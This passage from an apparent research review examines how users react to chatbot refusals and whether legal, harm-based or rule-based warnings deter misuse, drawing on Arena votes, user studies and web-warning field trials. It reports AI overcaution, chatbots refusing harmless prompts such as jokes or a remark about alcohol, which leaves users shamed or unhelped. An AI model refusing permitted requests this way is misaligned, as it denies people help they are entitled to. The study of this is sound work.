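Users still want the content after a refusal, and some turn to another source that will supply it. How many do so outside LMArena is hard to judge. People on the site see both replies side by side and can vote for the more permissive model with one click, while in everyday use they would have to find another chatbot and perhaps pay for it. Still, a company would not see this shift in its own logs.

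### Which refusals people prefer

In an early experiment, *As an AI Language Model, I Cannot* (2024), Wester, Schrills and colleagues had about 105 participants rate different ways of denying a request. According to Nahar and colleagues, participants found brief denials without a justification more frustrating, and less useful, appropriate and relevant, than more informative ones. Later studies have mostly refined this finding.

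In the largest study, *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 votes from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena). Normal answers won 36% of their comparisons, and the rest were losses or ties. Refusals for technical reasons, such as lacking access to current prices, won 16%. Refusals for ethical reasons won 8% overall and 4% when the other model gave a normal answer.

Pasch sorted refusals by the apparent motive for refusing, regardless of what the model wrote. The standard example of an ethical refusal is a reply to a question about hacking a computer: "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request." In this report's terms, that is a bare refusal. The 8% therefore mixes replies that cite harm, law or policy with replies that give no reason, so we can't use it to work out which of them voters minded most or to conclude that people hate moralising.

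Pasch also found that longer ethical refusals did better. A one-standard-deviation increase in length went with a 9-point higher chance of winning, which Pasch takes as a sign that users appreciate explanations and alternatives. But across all replies, including ordinary answers, the same increase went with a chance about 8 points higher, so voters may simply like long replies.

People were a little more forgiving when a refusal made sense. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time if OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt and 7% if it hadn't. They won 15% of the time when the prompt was about illegal activity. But 70% of the ethical refusals were responses to prompts that the tool had not flagged, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Much of the dislike that Pasch measured probably came from users who were reasonably annoyed that the chatbot had misread them.

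A controlled experiment can separate the effect of a refusal's style from the effect of the prompt. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, 480 Americans asked a simulated chatbot questions while imagining a good or a bad motive. One question was how to recover deleted messages from a phone, and participants imagined either helping a relative who had accidentally deleted family photos and messages or wanting to expose someone else's private conversations. On a scale from 1 to 7, each person rated full answers and four ways of holding back. The averages below are calculated from the researchers' estimates.

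| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Transparency | Ethically appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| General information, no open refusal | 4.1 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Refusal with a safer alternative | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Refusal without a reason | 2.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 3.6 |

Giving a reason made refusals seem much more transparent and somewhat more appropriate. Satisfaction rose less, by about 0.8 points, and remained far below the score for a full answer. The researchers did not vary the kind of reason, so the experiment does not show whether users respond differently to reasons based on harm, rules or law.

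The questions also seemed harmless. Participants could get a refusal for asking how vaccines work or what the benefits of a balanced diet are. The researchers chose such questions so that differences in the ratings would come from the motive rather than the question. But even a very good explanation will sound odd when it justifies refusing a harmless question, so the ratings may understate how well people accept a reason for refusing something plainly dangerous.

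Motive alone had almost no effect on the ratings, but it did affect how people reacted to refusals. Compared with a full answer, a refusal lowered satisfaction more among participants playing someone with a bad motive than among those playing someone with a good one, even when the refusal gave reasons. I would put little weight on this result, because the participants were only acting, the researchers couldn't check how seriously they took their roles, and people with real bad intentions rarely sign up for experiments.

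Explanations can also help less when a chatbot refuses more often. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, adding a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale when the system refused 2 of 18 questions, but only from 1.24 to 1.41 when it refused 4.

The system had only two reasons for refusing, both about the information it had found, so participants who saw four refusals saw each reason twice. This repetition may have done as much damage as the number of refusals. It may not have the same effect in refusals about harm, because gaps in a chatbot's knowledge reflect on the chatbot and not on the user. But a user who argues with a refusal often gets the same moral point several times in a row, and repeating it seems unlikely to make it more convincing.

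Interviews give a better idea of why people dislike refusals. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 professionals in the field, then interviewed 16 of them. When one user remarked that alcohol made them more tired than when they were young, the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice. The user felt watched, as if the chatbot had changed sides. Another described feeling ashamed when told that a topic was inappropriate, and a third thought flat refusals sounded "corporate".

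Several users preferred refusals that attributed the limit to the system. One praised the companion app Replika for saying that it was still learning how to talk about a topic. This fits Pasch's finding that technical refusals do better than ethical ones. In both cases, the reason may be that the refusal doesn't accuse the user of anything. Users disagreed about gentle redirection. One experienced user preferred flat refusals because they were at least easy to recognise.

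The sample is small, and only 13 of the 32 users had met a refusal while seeking support. For these users, the refusal itself can do harm. Tang and colleagues quote a professional who expected a hopeless person to conclude from a refusal that even the AI didn't want to help.

### Approval and evasion

None of these rating studies recorded whether people tried to get around the refusal. Ratings could still help predict this if annoyance is what makes people try, as reactance theory suggests. But there are good reasons to doubt that the refusal people like best is also the one they evade least.

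Users' ratings depend heavily on how much of their request is answered. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, users were most satisfied with full answers, less satisfied with general information, and least satisfied with refusals. A developer who used such ratings to choose a refusal would pick the one that reveals the most information. General information might satisfy a curious user, who then wouldn't need to try again, but it might also help a determined user ask a better question.

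People also like reasons that don't challenge their plans. If a jealous spouse asks for help reading a partner's messages, the reply "I have no access to other people's phones" avoids embarrassing the spouse but gives no reason not to read them. An appeal to the partner's privacy would give such a reason, but users would probably rate it lower.

A pleasant refusal may increase the number of visible retries. With GPT-4-Turbo, about 7 fewer users per 100 left after a long refusal than after a short one. In Kireyev's main data, nearly four in five of the non-empty messages after a refusal pressed for the refused content. If the extra users who stay behave like the others, about 5 more per 100 would try again in the same conversation. The log would therefore show fewer retries after short refusals, even if the users who left repeated their request in a new conversation a minute later.

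People can also dislike a refusal that does them good. Tang and colleagues interviewed a user who had come to think of ChatGPT as a friend, and who became angry and sad when it stopped discussing a subject and told him to seek help. Looking back, he thought it had done the right thing and wished he had listened sooner. If researchers had asked him to rate the refusal at the time, he would have rated it a failure.

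## Do legal warnings stop people better than appeals to harm?

Legal warnings probably stop more people when the act is borderline and the person feels traceable. In the most relevant experiment, about half of the people who tried to enter a pornography site turned back after a legal warning, compared with roughly two in five after an appeal to harm. On an anonymous search engine, however, appeals to harm led more people to click on an offer of help, and no message detectably reduced searches for illegal material. These studies are more relevant than the satisfaction research because they recorded what people did rather than how they rated a message. But most concern sexual material, and none tested a general-purpose chatbot's refusals.

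### How a threat is supposed to work

Deterrence theory treats an offence as a gamble. In the simplest version, a person goes ahead if

B > p × C

where B is what they expect to gain, p is their own estimate of the chance of getting caught and punished, and C is what the punishment would cost them. Suppose that reading a partner's messages is worth £100 to the jealous spouse, and that a prosecution would be as bad as losing £5,000. If the spouse puts the chance of prosecution at 1%, the expected cost is £50 and the spouse reads the messages. At 3% the expected cost is £150, and the spouse leaves the phone alone.

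Criminologists call p the certainty of punishment and C its severity. They also consider its speed, because people care less about punishment far in the future. We can represent this by multiplying the right-hand side by a number below 1 that shrinks as the delay grows.

In theory, tripling the severity of the punishment would deter the spouse as much as tripling its certainty. One possible reason certainty matters more in practice, as Nagin argues, is that getting caught has consequences besides the punishment. The spouse would lose the partner's trust whatever the size of the fine, so a larger fine increases only part of C, while a higher p gives more weight to all of it.

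A warning can change the user's estimate of the chance of arrest, but not the real chance. To work, it therefore has to be believable and contain something the user didn't already know. If the user thinks the chance of arrest is zero, the severity of the punishment makes no difference.

People who won't give up an offence may still commit it less often, or for shorter periods, to lower their chances of getting caught. Silic and Back, in *Deterrent Effects of Warnings on User's Behavior in Preventing Malicious Software Use*, call this restrictive deterrence. A chatbot user could react similarly to a legal warning, by asking fewer questions or disguising them better, which might look the same in a log as giving up.

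### The fake pornography site

*Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2022) tested warnings on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. The researchers had a commercial agency build a bodybuilding website and advertised it on social media to Australian men aged 18 to 30. The site carried real advertisements and a fake one for "barely legal" pornography, a legal genre with adult performers who look younger. They used this genre as a stand-in for child sexual abuse material, which they couldn't legally or ethically offer.

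When somebody clicked on the advertisement, software determined at random whether they saw a full-screen warning before the fake site's entrance page. The researchers recorded whether the person clicked "enter". Those who did got an error message about maintenance, since the site contained no pornography.

CrimeSolutions, a US government website that rates crime-prevention programmes, gives the warnings' wording. Each warning began with the same statement that the women on the site were just above the legal age but might look younger. A second sentence gave one of four reasons for staying away.

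*The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) adds new messages but doesn't independently confirm the 2022 result. The 2022 paper covers 419 people in five groups and the 2024 paper covers 474 in four, but both seem to report on the same experiment. The team's literature review, *Online messages to reduce users’ engagement with child sexual abuse material* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues), describes a single experiment with seven warnings, and the odds ratios in both papers are consistent with a shared comparison group of 100 people who saw no warning.

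| Type of warning | Content | People | Did not try to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100 | 27% |
| Harm to the viewer | "Health professionals believe this material may lead users to become sexually aroused by children" | 74 | 38% or a little more |
| Harm to the performers | "Health professionals believe the individuals shown may experience long-term feelings of distress" | 65 | 38% or a little more |
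| Police tracing | "Police may obtain IP addresses to track users" | 81 | 49% |
| Illegality | "Viewing this material may be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest" | 99 | 52% |
| Police tracing with a picture | A near-identical sentence and an image of an arrest | 117 | 65% |
| Helpline | Asks whether the user is concerned about their porn use and names a support service | 120 | 60% |
| Helpline with a picture | The same text and an image suggesting contemplation | 137 | 53% |

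(An IP address is a number that identifies an internet connection and can help the police find its owner.)

The warning about illegality raised the share of people who stopped from 27% with no warning to 52%, an odds ratio of 2.99. The message about police tracing had an odds ratio of 2.64 compared with no warning.

### Law against harm

Prichard and colleagues compared each warning with no warning, and both legal messages had statistically reliable effects. The harm messages had smaller effects that were not statistically reliable, according to a summary by Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026) in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*. Finding out whether legal messages work better requires comparing them directly with the harm messages, because two messages can fall on opposite sides of a significance threshold while differing very little in effect.

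The published summary gives a figure only for the weakest message, which stopped 38%. Suppose both harm messages stopped 38%, the assumption most favourable to the law. The illegality warning then beats either of them by 14 or 15 percentage points (95% interval from about zero to 30), and the message about police tracing does so by 11 or 12 points (from slightly below zero to about 27). Even then, neither legal message on its own reliably beats a harm message.

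Together, the two legal warnings stopped 92 of 180 people (51%), and the two harm warnings would have stopped 53 of 139 (38%). The difference is 13 points, with an interval from 2 to 24. This result is fragile, because the interval would include zero if the better harm message had stopped 43%. That is not very likely, since a message that stopped so many people would probably have differed reliably from no warning. The legal messages therefore probably worked better in this experiment, but their advantage could be anything from trivial to large.

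The harm messages were also rather weak. One warned of harm to the viewer, which is more like a health warning than an appeal to harm. Only the message about the performers appealed to concern for someone else, and just 65 people saw it. It cited unnamed health professionals on what adults in legal pornography "may" feel. A refusal such as "Your partner hasn't agreed to this" points to a specific victim the user knows, and might work much better.

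CrimeSolutions rates these warnings "Effective", but for this experiment it reviewed only the comparison between the illegality message and no message. It didn't compare legal warnings with appeals to harm, so the rating isn't evidence that developers should threaten users with the law instead.

### A helpline did as well as the police

The plain helpline message stopped 60% of people, which is the hardest result to explain with deterrence theory. The message didn't mention police, crime or a victim, yet it stopped more people than either legal warning without a picture. It beat the plain message about police tracing by 11 percentage points, with an interval from about −3 to 25, so the two may well be equally effective. Prichard and colleagues say in their review that the helpline result surprised them and that they had not yet decided how to interpret it.

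Any full-screen interruption may have given people a moment to reconsider. The question about their porn use may also have embarrassed them, or made them feel that somebody had noticed. The experiment can't separate these explanations from the effect of the wording, because the unwarned group saw no screen. A neutral screen, saying only that the user was about to leave the fitness site, would have shown how many people stop at any interruption.

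Without that comparison, we can't attribute the full 25-point gap between the illegality warning and no warning to mentioning the law, because an unknown part of it comes from the interruption. The helpline message also beat the harm messages by about 22 points, which is more than chance would easily produce. The harm messages therefore look unusually weak in this experiment, and the legal ones fairly ordinary.

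The figure for the police message was 49% without an image and 65% with an image of an arrest, while the figure for the helpline message was 60% without an image and 53% with one. In the review, the team suggests that the image made the police message more effective, but the 2024 paper concludes that images did not improve the warnings. Deterrence theory would predict an effect from the arrest image, since it could make getting caught seem more likely, but one striking comparison among several is weak evidence.

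### A warning about sharing images

Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) used the same fitness website for another trial, reported in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*. They advertised a fake site that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded their own sexual image of a woman. The 528 people who clicked were probably mostly men aged 18 to 32. Some went straight to the entrance page, while others first saw a warning that it is a crime to share sexual images of people who look under 18. The warning was endorsed by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. For one group, it came with a nine-second animation of a man uploading an image and getting arrested.

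Without a warning, 60% of people tried to enter, compared with 43% with the text alone and 38% with the animation. The difference between the two warnings was not reliable. Both were legal appeals, so the trial can't show whether an appeal to harm would have worked as well, but it does show at what point people gave up.

Of the 177 people who saw the text warning, 79 (45%) left at once. Another 22 went on to the entrance page and stopped there. Of the warned people who reached that page, 78% clicked "enter", compared with 64% of the unwarned people who reached it. The warning seems to have filtered out the least committed people, many of whom would have turned back a moment later anyway. That is why the share who tried to enter fell by only 17 points, even though 45% left at the warning. This fits the idea that wording mainly affects people who haven't made up their minds.

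Prichard and colleagues say the groups had 102, 177 and 249 members because their randomisation algorithm doesn't guarantee equal numbers. But a split this uneven would practically never happen if each person had an equal chance of joining each group. Perhaps the software made some groups more likely than others, which would be harmless. If instead some records went missing after people had joined a group, the comparison could be biased.

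### Warnings where the content is blocked

People in these trials could dismiss the warning and carry on, but a chatbot that refuses has already withheld the content. Search engines that block illegal material are a closer match to a chatbot refusal.

Ahmia is a search engine for Tor, a network that hides its users' IP addresses. It bans 1,281 search terms associated with child sexual abuse material. Anyone who enters one gets a warning and a link to ReDirection, an anonymous self-help programme, instead of results. In the 140 days that Ó Ciardha and colleagues studied, about 3.1 million searches, or 16% of the total, triggered a warning.

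From September to November 2025, the second half of that period, the researchers tested a neutral message and eight others. The eight consisted of a negative and a positive message on each of four themes: the law, harm to children, the user's ability to change, and the user's own distress. The negative legal message said that users risked arrest and could lose their relationships, job or freedom, while the positive one presented professional help as a way to keep them. The negative harm message included the sentence "Searching for and viewing sexual images of children adds to that harm."

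Ahmia showed a single message on most days, but on every tenth day it chose among the messages at random. It showed 162,873 warnings on the seven random days. People clicked a link to help after 12% of the neutral warnings. The negative harm message drew the most clicks, at about 20% (an odds ratio of 1.76 relative to the neutral message). The positive harm message came next, followed by the messages about law and the ability to change, and then those about distress.

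All eight messages ended with the same invitation to take a first step by getting support, which the neutral message lacked. That invitation may explain part of their advantage over the neutral message, but it can't explain why the harm messages did better than the legal ones, since both included it. The results are probably less precise than reported, because Ahmia doesn't identify its users and the analysis treats every warning as independent, even if one person triggered twenty of them. The harm messages also came out ahead when the researchers analysed the whole campaign, which makes the finding somewhat more credible.

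A click on a link is a long way from giving up illegal material, and the researchers found no sign that any message reduced banned searches. The odds ratios against the neutral message ranged from 0.94 to 1.05. But this part of the study could easily have missed an effect:

- It relied mainly on the days when everyone saw the same message. On the random days, nobody could tell which message had led to which later search.
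- The estimates were imprecise. For one message, the data were compatible with anything from a 16% fall in the odds to a 30% rise.
- The count included each person's first banned search, which came before the warning and which no wording could have prevented. If a message had stopped some people from searching again, the total would have fallen by less.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues offer another explanation, that there was little room left for improvement. Banned searches on Ahmia had already fallen by 58% between 2017 and 2024, after it introduced earlier measures.

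Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026) reports on a companion survey of more than 6,000 people who searched for such material. Three in four of those who had seen a warning said they had reflected on their behaviour or changed it. Because the figure combines the two, a person who thought for a second and searched again could truthfully give the same answer as one who stopped.

### Fewer repeat searches on Google

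Google can see whether somebody searches again, at least within a session. For over a decade, it has filtered the results and shown a box above them when a search seems to be looking for child sexual abuse material. In February 2025, it replaced the box in several countries. The old box had a warning that the material is illegal and links for reporting it. The new one kept the legal warning but put confidential help first and added information about harm and personal consequences.

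*Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared nine countries that got the new box with five that had no box. It measured how the share of sessions with a repeat search changed in each group, then subtracted one change from the other to remove trends that affect both groups (a method called difference-in-differences). The new box reduced the share of sessions with a repeat search by 3.8 percentage points (interval 2.6 to 5.0).

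The result holds only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, and the researchers had only about three weeks of data from before the change. When they repeated the analysis with European countries alone, the fall was 5.6 points. They had to abandon another check, which compared languages within countries, because the trends already differed before the launch. In the fifth week, many people in Denmark apparently turned to Google after a former politician was arrested there. They presumably searched once for the news and left, which made the comparison countries look better.

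The redesign changed the order, wording, layout and links together, so nobody can say which change worked. But the message already included a legal warning before the redesign, so telling people that the material was illegal had not achieved everything a message could.

The 3.8-point difference is also much smaller than the 25-point effect of the illegality warning on the fake pornography site. That makes sense, because Umbach and colleagues compared a new message with an old one, not with no message. A developer who rewrites an existing refusal is also replacing one message with another, as Google was.

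Some of the larger figures in this field lack a useful comparison. On Pornhub in the UK, users who searched for illegal material got a warning and a chatbot called reThink that pointed them to a support service. According to NWG Network, a child-protection organisation, a single warning ended such searches in 82% of sessions. Umbach and colleagues add that most of these users went on to watch legal videos or make other searches. But some would have searched only once even without a warning. The evaluation found that searches for illegal material fell while the chatbot was running, which is better evidence than the 82%.

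Similarly, *Creating Honeypots to Prevent Online Child Exploitation* (2022) cites a 67% fall in such searches in the year after Google and Microsoft introduced warnings together with blocking. The warnings, the blocking or both could have caused the fall.

### Why the results differ

Legal warnings seemed to work better than appeals to harm on the fake pornography site, but appeals to harm worked better on Ahmia. The most obvious difference is that on the fake site the researchers counted people who stopped, by not clicking "enter", while on Ahmia they counted people who started something else, by clicking on a help link. A threat of arrest may persuade someone to close a browser without persuading them to visit a website about their own offence, even one that promises anonymity.

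People made a similar distinction when asked to judge the messages in a study by Ó Ciardha and others, which Umbach and colleagues summarise. They expected messages about the law and harm to be best at deterring further searching, and messages about relieving distress and taking control to be best at encouraging people to seek help. The second prediction failed on Ahmia, where the distress messages did worst of the eight. This is a reason for caution about studies that ask people which refusal would work on them.

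Anonymity also matters. A man on an ordinary fitness website could believe the police might trace him. Ó Ciardha and colleagues note that such threats are less credible on Tor, where tracing an IP address isn't feasible. In the inequality, p is close to zero there, so a large C adds little. But the legal messages on Ahmia still got more clicks than the neutral one, so this can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps some users worried about arrest despite Tor, or the mention of losing a job or a relationship made them think about their lives more generally.

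The warnings also differed in how much new information they contained. "Barely legal" pornography is supposed to be legal, so a message that viewing it might lead to arrest would have been news to many visitors. People who use Tor to search for child sexual abuse material already know that it is illegal, which may be why they use Tor. The harm warning gave the Tor searchers more to consider, because sexual abuse clearly harms children and some searchers may have avoided thinking about their own part in it. Visitors looking for "barely legal" pornography could more easily doubt that adult performers suffer long-term distress.

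Finally, visitors to the fitness site came across the advertisement by chance, and some were merely curious, whereas Ahmia's users had installed special software and typed in a banned term. No study has varied these differences one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

### Hackers, malware and letters

An experiment on computer security comes closer than any of these to comparing rules, law and harm. Silic and Back put a free PDF editor online. When people started it, they saw either no warning or one of three that the software chose at random. With no warning, 10% quit. The share was 34% when the warning said the program could be against security policies, 44% when it said using the program was illegal and monitored, and 63% when it said the program could damage their hard disk and erase their data.

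The legal warning did 10 points better than the policy warning, with an interval from about 1 to 19, and the warning about damage did 19 points better than the legal one. But the damage was to the user's own computer, so that warning appealed to self-interest. The policy warning also had a plainer design than the others. The counts are of program starts, not people, and fall slightly short of the paper's own total. The experiment suggests that a concrete, immediate loss is more persuasive than a vague legal risk, but it doesn't show whether people care as much about someone else's loss.

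Other research on warnings is only suggestive. Silic and Back cite work on hackers which suggests that repeated warnings may shorten break-ins, especially if intruders believe someone is monitoring them. That would fit the importance of certainty in deterrence. But people differ in how much they believe warnings. In a study that Prichard and colleagues describe, adolescents thought a warning that the police might be called was less effective than adults did, possibly because the adolescents knew more about technology and didn't believe the warning.

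Prichard and colleagues also mention letters that may have reduced insurance fraud and tax evasion. The insurance experiment tested deterrence and the tax experiment tested social norms, so comparing them can't show whether an audit threat works better than a moral appeal. Tax letters would be a good way to test this, because a tax authority can carry out its threat and check its records to see who paid.

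### What carries over to a chatbot

The large odds ratios don't apply to chatbot refusals because they compare a warning with no warning, and a refusal interrupts the user whatever reason it gives. The relevant figures are the differences between messages. These are the legal message's uncertain 13-point advantage on the fake pornography site and the 3.8 points Google gained by redesigning its box.

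Even these findings may be too optimistic, because the researchers measured what people did next on the same website, usually within minutes. Clicking "enter" or searching again was itself the offence, or a stand-in for it. Asking a chatbot about a partner's phone is usually not a crime, but the user may commit one later, after closing the chat. To prevent that, a legal warning would have to stay in the user's mind for hours, and none of these trials measured whether warnings last that long.

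A legal warning seems most likely to work when the user doesn't know that the act is illegal. The jealous spouse may see reading the messages as a private matter between two people, much as visitors to the fitness site may have thought the pornography was legal. Learning that it can be a crime could change the spouse's decision. Someone who asks how to build a bomb already knows it is illegal, so the warning would give them no new information.

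Whether users believe the threat will depend on the service. A chatbot account is often linked to an email address or payment details, so its owner has less reason to feel anonymous than a Tor user. But users who think the company can identify them may still not expect the police to act. A developer could make users think they are more likely to be caught by hinting at surveillance, though the hint might be false.

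The trials also give some support to offering help. On the fake site, a message that only mentioned a helpline did about as well as the police message, and Google's improvement came when it put help first. For the spouse, a refusal might similarly combine advice on how to talk to the partner with a sentence about the law or the partner's privacy. The Ahmia messages all combined a reason with an offer of help, but no trial compared such a combination with each of its parts.

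Like the chatbot logs, these studies don't show whether people went elsewhere. Umbach and colleagues couldn't distinguish people who gave up from people who switched from Google to Tor. Some legal warnings seem more likely than others to send people elsewhere. "Reading someone's messages can be a crime" applies wherever the user gets the instructions, and so does an appeal to the partner's privacy. But a warning that someone may trace the conversation applies only to that conversation, so a spouse who fears only being traced can ask a model that runs on their own laptop instead.

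## Does naming the rule make people follow it?

Stating a rule seems to make more people follow it, at least in online communities. When a large science forum posted its rules above some discussions, the share of newcomers' comments that complied rose by about 8 percentage points. This may not carry over to AI refusals. Newcomers to a forum usually want their comments to stay up, and following the rules helps with that, but a jealous spouse who asks a chatbot about a partner's phone wants what the rule forbids.

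### Why a rule might work

A rule appeal could change what a user does in at least four ways:

- Learning: the user didn't know that the request was off limits.
- Social norms: the rule suggests that other people behave differently, or would disapprove.
- Fairness: the user regards the rule and its enforcement as fair. The psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people obey rules more readily when they do, a theory called procedural justice.
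- Fear: the user expects to lose something, such as their account.

A chatbot can teach someone a rule as well as a forum moderator can, but it can't show them a community that follows it. How far the findings apply to refusals depends on how much of the effect came from learning the rule and how much from seeing others follow it.

### Rules above a science discussion

*Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes a 29-day experiment on r/science, a Reddit forum that then had 13.5 million subscribers. Its volunteer moderators had removed roughly 52% of newcomers' comments in the previous month. Software randomly chose which of 2,190 discussions got a notice at the top that listed the rules, explained the penalties and gave the number of moderators. The moderators hid the notices from themselves so that they would judge all comments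 alike.

With the notice, newcomers' comments were 8 percentage points more likely to follow the rules. But newcomers also wrote 70% more comments, so moderators may still have had more to remove. If they remove 52 of every 100 newcomer comments without the notice, they would remove 44% of 170 with it, or about 75.

The extra comments also make it hard to tell why compliance rose. As Matias points out, the software could observe only people who commented. The notice may have attracted people who were already more careful, without changing anyone's behaviour. On the same rough figures, this would explain the whole effect if 67% of the additional comments complied, compared with 48% of the usual ones. A refusal can't affect who makes the request, because it comes afterwards.

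In an earlier analysis, Matias (2016) estimated that compliance rose by 7.3 percentage points among newcomers but only 2.2 among all commenters. Newcomers wrote about 30% of the comments, and 30% of 7.3 is 2.2, so the regulars may not have changed at all. Regulars saw the same penalties and number of moderators, but they presumably knew the rules already. This suggests that the increase came from newcomers learning the rules rather than fearing the penalties, although regulars also had less room to improve.

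Later trials have had mixed results. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) cites one on Nextdoor, a network for neighbours, in which a single screen of guidelines reduced the number of comments reported for review. In another, on Twitter, a prompt to reconsider an offensive reply reduced such replies immediately and later. But in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024) showed 4,081 people one of several messages before they used an imitation social media feed. Some messages described what other people do or approve of. None detectably reduced engagement with harmful posts. People may care less about the norms of an imitation feed than about those of a community they want to join.

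### Explaining a removal

A refusal comes after a request, so it is more like the message a moderator sends after removing a post. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) examined 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who got an explanation for a removal had lower odds of having later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which is encouraging for chatbots that explain their refusals.

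However, Jhaver and colleagues didn't randomly assign explanations. Moderators may explain a rule to a promising newcomer but not to a troll, and communities that explain removals may also have clearer rules. A statistical model can adjust for these differences only if the data include them.

*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) studied 11.8 million Reddit removals from 2021 to 2025. It included only cases in which a moderator or bot had addressed the user by name, so it could compare messages with each other but not with sending no message. Users scored high on compliance if they continued posting but did not keep having posts removed. On a scale from 0 to 1, average compliance was about 0.05 higher after a message from a bot than after one from an individual moderator, and 0.08 higher than after one from a moderator team's shared account.

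Zhou and colleagues suggest that people find a bot impersonal and don't feel judged by it. If so, chatbots might do better to cite a rule than to scold. But the bots and the individual moderators handled different cases. About 55% of the bots' messages concerned the account itself, for example that it was too new, compared with 15% of the moderators' messages. Someone whose account is too new only has to wait. This difference in cases can't explain the whole gap between bots and moderators, because the gap remained within each type of violation and was larger for harmful content. Bots may still get the easier cases within each type, though.

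Compliance also varied with the type of violation, averaging 0.88 after formatting mistakes and 0.77 after harmful or illegal content. Repeat violations were more common after long explanations, especially for harmful content, perhaps because moderators write at length to people who are already arguing with them.

Both Reddit studies measure later violations by later removals, so a user who learned to hide violations would look like one who had reformed. Zhou and colleagues say it is unclear whether people who stay after an explanation have accepted the norm or found a way around it. Similarly, a chatbot user who stops triggering refusals may have stopped seeking prohibited help or found a way to get it.

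There is some evidence that perceived fairness affects whether people follow rules. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users whose posts had been removed. Those who had received an explanation or read the guidelines were more likely to think the removal was fair and to post again. Tyler and colleagues reported in 2021 that Facebook users who thought the removal of their post was fair were less likely to break the rules again. But people who already respect rules may be more likely both to call a removal fair and to behave afterwards, so it is hard to tell from a survey whether the sense of fairness itself made a difference.

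A stated rule may improve people's opinion of those in charge only temporarily. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025), a study of 5,225 communities, found that members thought better of how their community was run immediately after it added a rule, but that this effect typically faded after about six months.

### Warnings about losing an account

Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues, in *Short of Suspension*, tested fear of suspension on Twitter in 2020. They found 27 users whom Twitter had just suspended and 4,327 of their followers who regularly used hateful words. They randomly divided these followers into six groups that got different warnings and one that got none. Each warning was a public tweet from a little-known account, telling the follower that they could lose their account too.

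Before the experiment, about 7% of the followers' tweets contained a word from a list of hateful terms. A warning lowered that share by 0.7 percentage points over the next week, a relative drop of 10%. For someone who tweets eight times a day, that is about 0.4 fewer hateful tweets in the week. The effect was gone a month later. The researchers counted only words on the list, so a user who switched to coded insults would also have appeared to improve.

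The six versions of the warning varied how costly, credible or legitimate the threat of suspension seemed. The differences in their effects were too small to rule out chance, but the versions that stressed the cost of suspension did worst. The best version reduced hateful language by perhaps 15 to 20%. According to *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, 2021), it politely acknowledged the user's right to speak before mentioning suspension.

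That counts slightly against the idea that the warnings worked through fear. Yildirim and colleagues suggest that the warnings may simply have made people think about their language. They can't test this, because every warning mentioned suspension and the comparison group got no tweet. A tweet that only stated the rule would have helped separate the effect of fear from that of reflection.

Facebook's own warnings seem to have had a larger and longer effect. Its software scores comments for violence and incitement. Above one threshold it hides the comment without telling the author, and above a higher one it deletes the comment and sends a warning. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, compared comments just above each threshold with those just below it. Such comments are nearly alike, so a sudden difference in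 what their authors do next probably comes from Facebook's action. (This method is called regression discontinuity.)

Among people with no recent violation, deleting a comment and warning its author roughly halved the number of further comments hidden or deleted in the next week, from about 0.23 per person. The reduction in violations lasted for all four weeks of the study. People also commented less overall, but that effect faded. Hiding a comment had no detectable effect.

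This fits the idea that people can't learn from a penalty they don't know about. But deletion both informs the author and removes the comment. Removing the comment may end an argument that would have led to more violations, and the study can't separate the two effects. Repeat offenders got a one-day suspension as well as the warning, yet their violations fell by about as much in the first week as those of first-time offenders. The harsher penalty may have added little, or repeat offenders may be harder to influence.

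Seeing fewer violations by others doesn't seem to be enough to make people follow a rule. In one of their trials, Grüning and Katsaros removed nearly all offensive posts from the feeds of 50,000 Nextdoor members. These members wrote no fewer offensive posts than another 50,000 who had an ordinary feed. But the filtering may hardly have changed their impression of their neighbours, because in the earlier trial fewer than 1% of the comments people saw had been reported as offensive.

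### A rule without a reason

When a chatbot says only that something is against its guidelines, the user isn't told the reason for the rule. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, tested how many people obey such a rule. Participants moved a circle across a screen with a red traffic light in its path, while their pay shrank every second. The instructions stated that the rule was to wait for green and gave no reason. Waiting cost people about half their pay, jumping the light hurt nobody, and there was no penalty for it. Even so, 55% to 70% waited.

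In a further experiment, the researchers added consequences one at a time.

| What participants were told | Share who obeyed |
|---|---|
| The rule alone | 55% |
| Breaking it also cancels a $1 donation to the Red Cross | 61% |
| The same, plus a 10% chance of losing all their pay | 62% |
| The same, plus a 90% chance of losing all their pay | 78% |

This is the closest these studies come to comparing rules, harm and punishment side by side. Harm to someone else raised rule-following by about 7 points, an unlikely punishment by almost nothing, and a near-certain one by about 16. Deterrence theory would predict the weak effect of the unlikely punishment, since a 10% risk of losing everything is worth taking when waiting means losing half.

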